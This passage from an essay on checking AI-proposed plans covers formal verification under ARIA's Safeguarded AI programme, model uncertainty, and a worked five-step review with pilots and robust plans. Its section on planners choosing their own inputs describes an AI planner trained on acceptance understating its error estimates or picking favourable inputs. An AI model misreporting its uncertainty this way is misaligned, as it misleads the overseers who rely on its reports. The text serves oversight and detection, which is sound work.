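The British research agency ARIA has funded work on this approach since 2024 through a programme called Safeguarded AI. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explains why the programme cancelled a plan to develop specialised AI systems. General-purpose models had improved faster than expected, and Dalrymple thought they would soon have many of the necessary skills anyway. The programme moved the plan's £18 million to tools for writing and checking formal models.

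The original programme also aimed to build agreement that powerful AI should act only through verified "gatekeepers". In *Safeguarded AI*, the revised programme thesis of May 2026, Ammann considers timely international agreement less likely. The programme now starts with cybersecurity, where an earlier American project had shown that verified software could withstand sustained attacks, even aboard a crewed helicopter. Later applications could include planning tools for supply chains and energy grids, with guarantees that hold relative to a formal model.

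Ammann expects AI systems to do more and more of the proving. Trust then depends on the specifications and assumptions, so people have to examine those.

### Putting doubt into the world model

A world model can include uncertainty about its own accuracy. Ammann wants the programme's models to handle both Bayesian uncertainty, which assigns probabilities to the possibilities, and Knightian uncertainty, which doesn't.

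Suppose the hospital runs out of the drug 0.5% of the time under one model and 8% of the time under another. If the overseer gives the second model a 5% probability, the overall chance of running out is 0.95 × 0.5% + 0.05 × 8%, or about 0.9%, so the plan meets the 1% limit. If nobody can justify a probability, the plan has to meet the limit under both models, much as in distributionally robust optimization, and it fails under the second.

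Neither approach helps if every model on the list is wrong in the same way. *Epistemic Traps* (2026) makes this criticism of Dalrymple and colleagues, arguing that a policy can pass the verifier and still be catastrophic if the whole class of models is misspecified. The paper's own definition of safety requires every behaviour that persists in the long run to be safe. That is closer to what an overseer wants, but applying it requires knowledge of the real environment, which the overseer lacks.

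Other researchers narrow the guarantee. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (Delgrange, 2026) proposes certificates that report both whether a plan meets its specification and how well the world model matches the environment. In one example, a delivery robot trained mainly in a warehouse's main corridor finds a shortcut. Its model predicts that the shortcut is safe, but the training data included no forklifts there, so the verifier should mark that route as uncertified.

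*World Models in Pieces* (2026) gives a mathematical reason for such limits. A guarantee that must cover every possible goal can become vacuous, because a few hard goals determine its strength. The paper therefore certifies only the parts of an agent's implied world model that the agent's performance shows to be accurate.

Delgrange also describes safe policy improvement, an existing rule for accepting changes. The system keeps every world model that is consistent with the data and accepts a new plan only if it improves on the current one under all of them. This suits an overseer who can safely keep the current plan. But existing methods need a lot of data and don't scale to general problems. Delgrange's wider proposal is also a research agenda, not a tested system.

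A proof with explicit assumptions makes mistakes easier to trace. The system in *Algebraic World Model* (2026) learns the rules of puzzle-like environments by acting in them. It then uses the proof-checking language Lean to prove what is possible under those rules, including for sequences of actions it has never tried. If a proved prediction fails, the error must be in a learned rule and not in the reasoning. However, the tests used environments with immediate, visible feedback, whereas a company may need months to discover that its demand forecast was wrong.

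### What the critics say

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson objects that proofs apply to systems of symbols, not to the physical world. Engineers verified the Perseverance Mars lander's software against internal bugs, but they had no proof that the lander would land. Dickson cites figures suggesting that about half of Mars missions have failed and that software accounts for about 20% of the risk. On those figures, perfect software would lower the failure rate only from about 50% to about 40%.

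Even a good model needs accurate data about the current state of the world. Dickson also points out that a buyer who receives a proof about a machine still has to know that their machine is the one the proof describes. Ammann lists this among the programme's open problems.

Dickson accepts that AI will help with proving theorems, but expects it to help less with building models and collecting data. Rapid progress in automated proof therefore doesn't resolve the main objection.

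A commenter on Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* says Dickson attacks a broader claim than the one Dalrymple and colleagues made. Dalrymple and colleagues suggested proving that a DNA synthesizer can't make certain pathogens, which doesn't require simulating the effect of every DNA sequence on a human body. Steve Omohundro, who co-wrote a related proposal with Max Tegmark, adds in the comments that engineers can design systems to be easier to verify. Another commenter agrees that it's possible to prove that a program will never run two motors in opposite directions. Proving that it won't trigger an unknown bug in somebody else's database is much harder, because the proof would need a description of everything the program might affect.

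Hatfield-Dodds, in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, supports using AI to write verified software but doesn't think this can replace work on AI safety. Young, in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, argues that the limits on specifying safe behaviour are fundamental, partly because even simple forms of self-verification are NP-complete. That makes proofs hard to find in general, but every "yes" answer to an NP-complete problem has a proof that a computer can check quickly. An overseer can leave the search to the planner, so NP-completeness is less of an obstacle than the difficulty of writing the specification.

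A proof can show that an ordinary business plan never requires a driver to be in two trucks at once, but an overseer needs other evidence that customers will order what the forecast predicts.

### Five checks, in order

Suppose an AI system proposes a new distribution network and estimates a gain of $10 million over the current one, with a standard error of $6 million. Switching would cost $3 million. Similar plans in the past gained $2 million on average, with a standard deviation of $3 million.

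The overseer can start with the cheap checks that could end the review, and leave the expensive ones until last.

**1. What does the certificate assume?** The overseer should read the objective, constraints and inputs before the claimed gain. Jin and colleagues describe a manufacturer that knows its four suppliers' price ranges but still has to decide whether its plan must withstand all four charging their highest prices at once. The overseer should know who made such choices.

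The company must also be able to carry out the plan. Van de Poll warns that a recommendation may call for a change the organisation can't make, or that staff may do something different from what the analysis evaluated. If the certificate covers a different plan or leaves out a constraint, the overseer should send it back.

**2. How accurate is each input?** The planner should list each important input's source, its likely error, and how much that error could change the gain. Suppose errors in demand, fuel prices and wages contribute standard errors of 5, 3 and 1.5 to the estimated gain. If they are independent, the total is √(5² + 3² + 1.5²), or about 6. Halving the error in demand lowers the total to 4.2, while halving the error in wages lowers it only to 5.9, so the company should improve its demand forecast first.

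If the three errors share a cause and always go in the same direction, they add up to 9.5 instead of 6. The usual Bayesian discount then cuts the expected gain to 2.7, less than the switching cost.

Wang and colleagues write that errors in a learned world model can enter through observations, memory, predicted dynamics, evaluation, execution or feedback, and then spread to later decisions.

**3. How many plans and evaluations did the planner try?** If the standard error really is 6 and the system evaluated each plan once, the discount keeps a fifth of the difference between the claimed gain and the gain from past plans. The expected gain is then 2 + 0.2 × 8 = 3.6, no matter how many unrelated plans the system compared.

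The expected gain falls to only about 1.6 if the system evaluated this one plan ten times, with independent errors, and reported only the highest result. An average plan would then produce a claim of about 2 + 1.54 × 6 = 11.2, so a claim of 10 is slightly lower than expected. The overseer therefore needs a log of every evaluation, including the ones the planner discarded.

**4. Does the plan survive changes to its inputs?** The overseer can recalculate the same plan with different inputs, as described earlier, and should change inputs together if they tend to go wrong together. This can reveal a sudden failure that the standard error doesn't show.

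**5. What does an independent evaluation show?** The best evidence comes from real outcomes that weren't used to choose the plan. A model's forecast is a poor substitute. Bastani and colleagues showed that a forecast can greatly overstate a plan's gain even if the model is accurate and the plan is evaluated on separate data.

Splitting the data also requires a lot of data. According to Bastani and colleagues, the most effective version needs four samples: one to train the model that guides the choice of policy, one to choose the policy, one to train the model that evaluates it, and one for the evaluation itself. The evaluation comes last partly because the planner shouldn't see the score and try again.

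### Which method answers which doubt?

No single method covers all five checks. The table matches each doubt with a method and with a condition under which that method fails.

| Doubt | Method | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| The solver may have missed a better plan | Certificate of optimality | The stated problem is wrong |
| The program may not match the stated problem | Comparison of costs and feasibility at many decisions | The tests miss the error, or both versions leave out the same thing |
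| The winning estimate may be too high | Bayesian discount | The prior is wrong, or the planner understates the noise |
| The plan may fit only the data used to choose it | Held-out evaluation | The planner reuses the test data, or the future differs from the past |
| The model may have the wrong form | Pilot, or weighted outcomes from past random decisions | The pilot is small or untypical, or past decisions weren't random |
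| Inputs may vary within known limits | Robust optimization | The true errors exceed what the plan protects against |
| The probabilities may be wrong | Distributionally robust optimization | The true distribution lies outside the ambiguity set, perhaps because the plan changes it |
| Nobody can bound the error of each plan | Random choice among the better ordinary plans | Ordinary plans already cause too much harm on average |
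| Conditions may change after approval | Monitoring, with a safe backup plan | The first visible error is already a disaster |

Ammann's thesis includes the last method in two forms. One is a monitor that compares new observations with the world model. The other combines a main controller, a monitor and a backup controller, and has one certificate covering all three.

### Accept, pilot, ask for a robust plan or refuse?

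Suppose the distribution plan passes the first three checks. Its expected gain is 3.6, only 0.6 more than the switching cost of 3. The remaining uncertainty has a standard deviation of 2.7, so there is a 41% chance that switching loses money.

The company could first run a pilot with a standard error of 3. If the pilot indicates a gain of 4, the overseer combines the two figures, weighting each by one divided by its variance. The variance of the discounted estimate is 7.2 and that of the pilot is 9, so the new expected gain is

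(3.6/7.2 + 4/9) / (1/7.2 + 1/9) ≈ 3.8.

The standard deviation falls to 2.0 and the chance of a loss falls to 35%. The pilot has hardly changed the expected gain, but there was about a 37% chance of a result below 2.25, which would have brought the expected gain under 3.

As van de Poll puts it, information is valuable when it can change a choice that matters. The overseer can work out how valuable before running the pilot. Let d be the distance between the expected gain and the switching cost, and let s be the standard deviation of the change that the pilot will make to the expected gain. Here s is √(7.2 − 4) ≈ 1.8, because the pilot reduces the variance from 7.2 to 4. With z = d/s, the pilot is worth

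s × [φ(z) − z(1 − Φ(z))],

where φ is the height of the standard bell curve at z and Φ is the probability of a value below z. The table applies this to different switching costs, assuming that the pilot costs 0.2 and that waiting for the result costs nothing.

| Switching cost | Expected net gain without a pilot | Value of the pilot | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.6 | 0.06 | Accept |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.45 | Pilot |
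| 4 | −0.4 | 0.53 | Pilot |
| 6 | −2.4 | 0.07 | Refuse |

A pilot is most useful when the decision is close, even if the plan looks slightly unprofitable. At a switching cost of 3, even a perfectly accurate pilot would be worth only about 0.8. After the first pilot returns 4, a second one of the same kind would be worth about 0.16, which is less than its cost, so the company should accept the plan.

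This calculation assumes that the fourth check found no sudden failure. Suppose the plan leaves no spare warehouse capacity, and an error in the demand forecast could halt deliveries, causing a loss of 50. The overseer puts the chance of this at 5%, and neither the claimed gain nor the record of past plans includes such a stoppage. The expected loss is 2.5, which turns the net gain of 0.6 into a net loss of 1.9.

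A pilot is a poor way to investigate this problem, because a single trial would miss a 5% risk 95% of the time. The overseer should ask for a robust plan with spare capacity. If the spare capacity costs 0.3 and prevents the stoppage, the net gain is 0.3, so the plan is worth accepting.

A robust plan is possible only if someone can say roughly how far demand might differ from the forecast. If nobody can, and a failure would be severe and irreversible, the overseer should refuse the plan. The overseer should also refuse if the planner won't disclose its assumptions or its discarded evaluations, since the overseer then can't tell whether 3.6 is the right figure.

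### When the planner chooses its own inputs

The discount depends on the standard error, which often comes from the planner. If the planner reports a standard error of 3 instead of 6, the discount removes only half of the claim's lead over past plans, and the expected gain rises from 3.6 to 6. If developers reward an AI system whenever an overseer accepts its plan, training will favour whatever makes acceptance more likely, including overconfident error estimates, even if the system doesn't intend to deceive anyone.

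An overseer can compare a planner's past claims with results by taking each earlier plan's claimed gain, subtracting the measured gain, and dividing by the standard error the planner reported. If the reported errors and the measurements were accurate, these ratios should have a standard deviation of roughly 1. If it is 2, the overseer should double the planner's reported errors. With 20 plans, the overseer can estimate this standard deviation only to within about 16%. The record is also a poor guide if the planner has changed its methods.

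An overseer can also check the reported error against the spread of the claims. True gains have a standard deviation of 3 in this example. Errors with a standard deviation of 3 would give the claims a standard deviation of about 4.2, and errors of 6 would raise that to 6.7. An overseer who sees a standard deviation much higher than 4.2 in the claims has reason to doubt a reported error of 3, even before any results arrive.

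**Choosing favourable inputs** can do more damage than understating the error. Suppose the gain depends equally on ten inputs with independent errors, each contributing a standard error of 1.9, so that the gain's total standard error is 6. If the planner has three equally reliable estimates of each input and uses the most favourable, each choice adds on average 0.85 standard errors, or about 1.6, to the claimed gain, and all ten add about 16. Using the most favourable of three complete analyses would add only about 5.

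An auditor who examined the ten inputs one at a time might accept them all, because each comes from a respectable source. The auditor also has to ask which other estimates the planner had available. It is safer to have a separate team choose the inputs before the search begins, when nobody knows which plan those inputs will favour.

Dalrymple points out in ARIA's interview that a trusted proof checker is harder for an AI system to exploit than a set of tests, because a proof has to cover every case. But the checker doesn't stop a planner from choosing convenient assumptions. Ammann wants tools that help people find hidden assumptions and counterexamples, and acknowledges that how much AI helps with this work depends on how reliable and well aligned the systems are.

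The overseer should also decide where and when to run a pilot. If the planner picks the easiest region, or gives the region unusual attention during the trial, the results can be as misleading as the original forecast.

### Caution counted twice

An overseer can also be too cautious. Suppose the planner offers a different robust plan, with an expected gain of 9 and a guaranteed gain of 4. The guarantee holds if the expected gain is too high by no more than 5. The standard error is still 6 and the switching cost still 3. There are three ways to read these figures:

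| Method | Gain used for the decision | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Take the guarantee at face value | 4 | Accept |
| Discount the expected gain | 2 + 0.2 × (9 − 2) = 3.4 | Accept |
| Discount the guarantee | 2 + 0.2 × (4 − 2) = 2.4 | Refuse |

The last method counts the same errors twice. The planner has already subtracted 5 to allow for an overestimate, and the overseer then treats the remaining 4 as if it were an unbiased estimate. The company therefore rejects a plan worth slightly more than its cost.

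Taking the guarantee at face value is also wrong here, although it happens to give the right decision. Given the claim of 9 and the record of past plans, the true gain has about a 59% chance of being below 4. The uncertainty set covers only errors smaller than one standard error, so it is too small to support a guarantee.

The overseer can avoid both mistakes by asking for the expected gain and the guarantee separately. The discount applies to the expected gain. If the company also needs protection against a bad outcome, the planner should build the uncertainty set around the discounted inputs and report how far the set extends.

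Margins can also accumulate before the plan reaches the overseer. If a forecaster, a warehouse manager and the optimization model each add 10% to expected demand, the company prepares for 133 units when it expects to sell 100. Each margin may look reasonable on its own. The planner should therefore list them all, and the overseer should ask which error each one covers.
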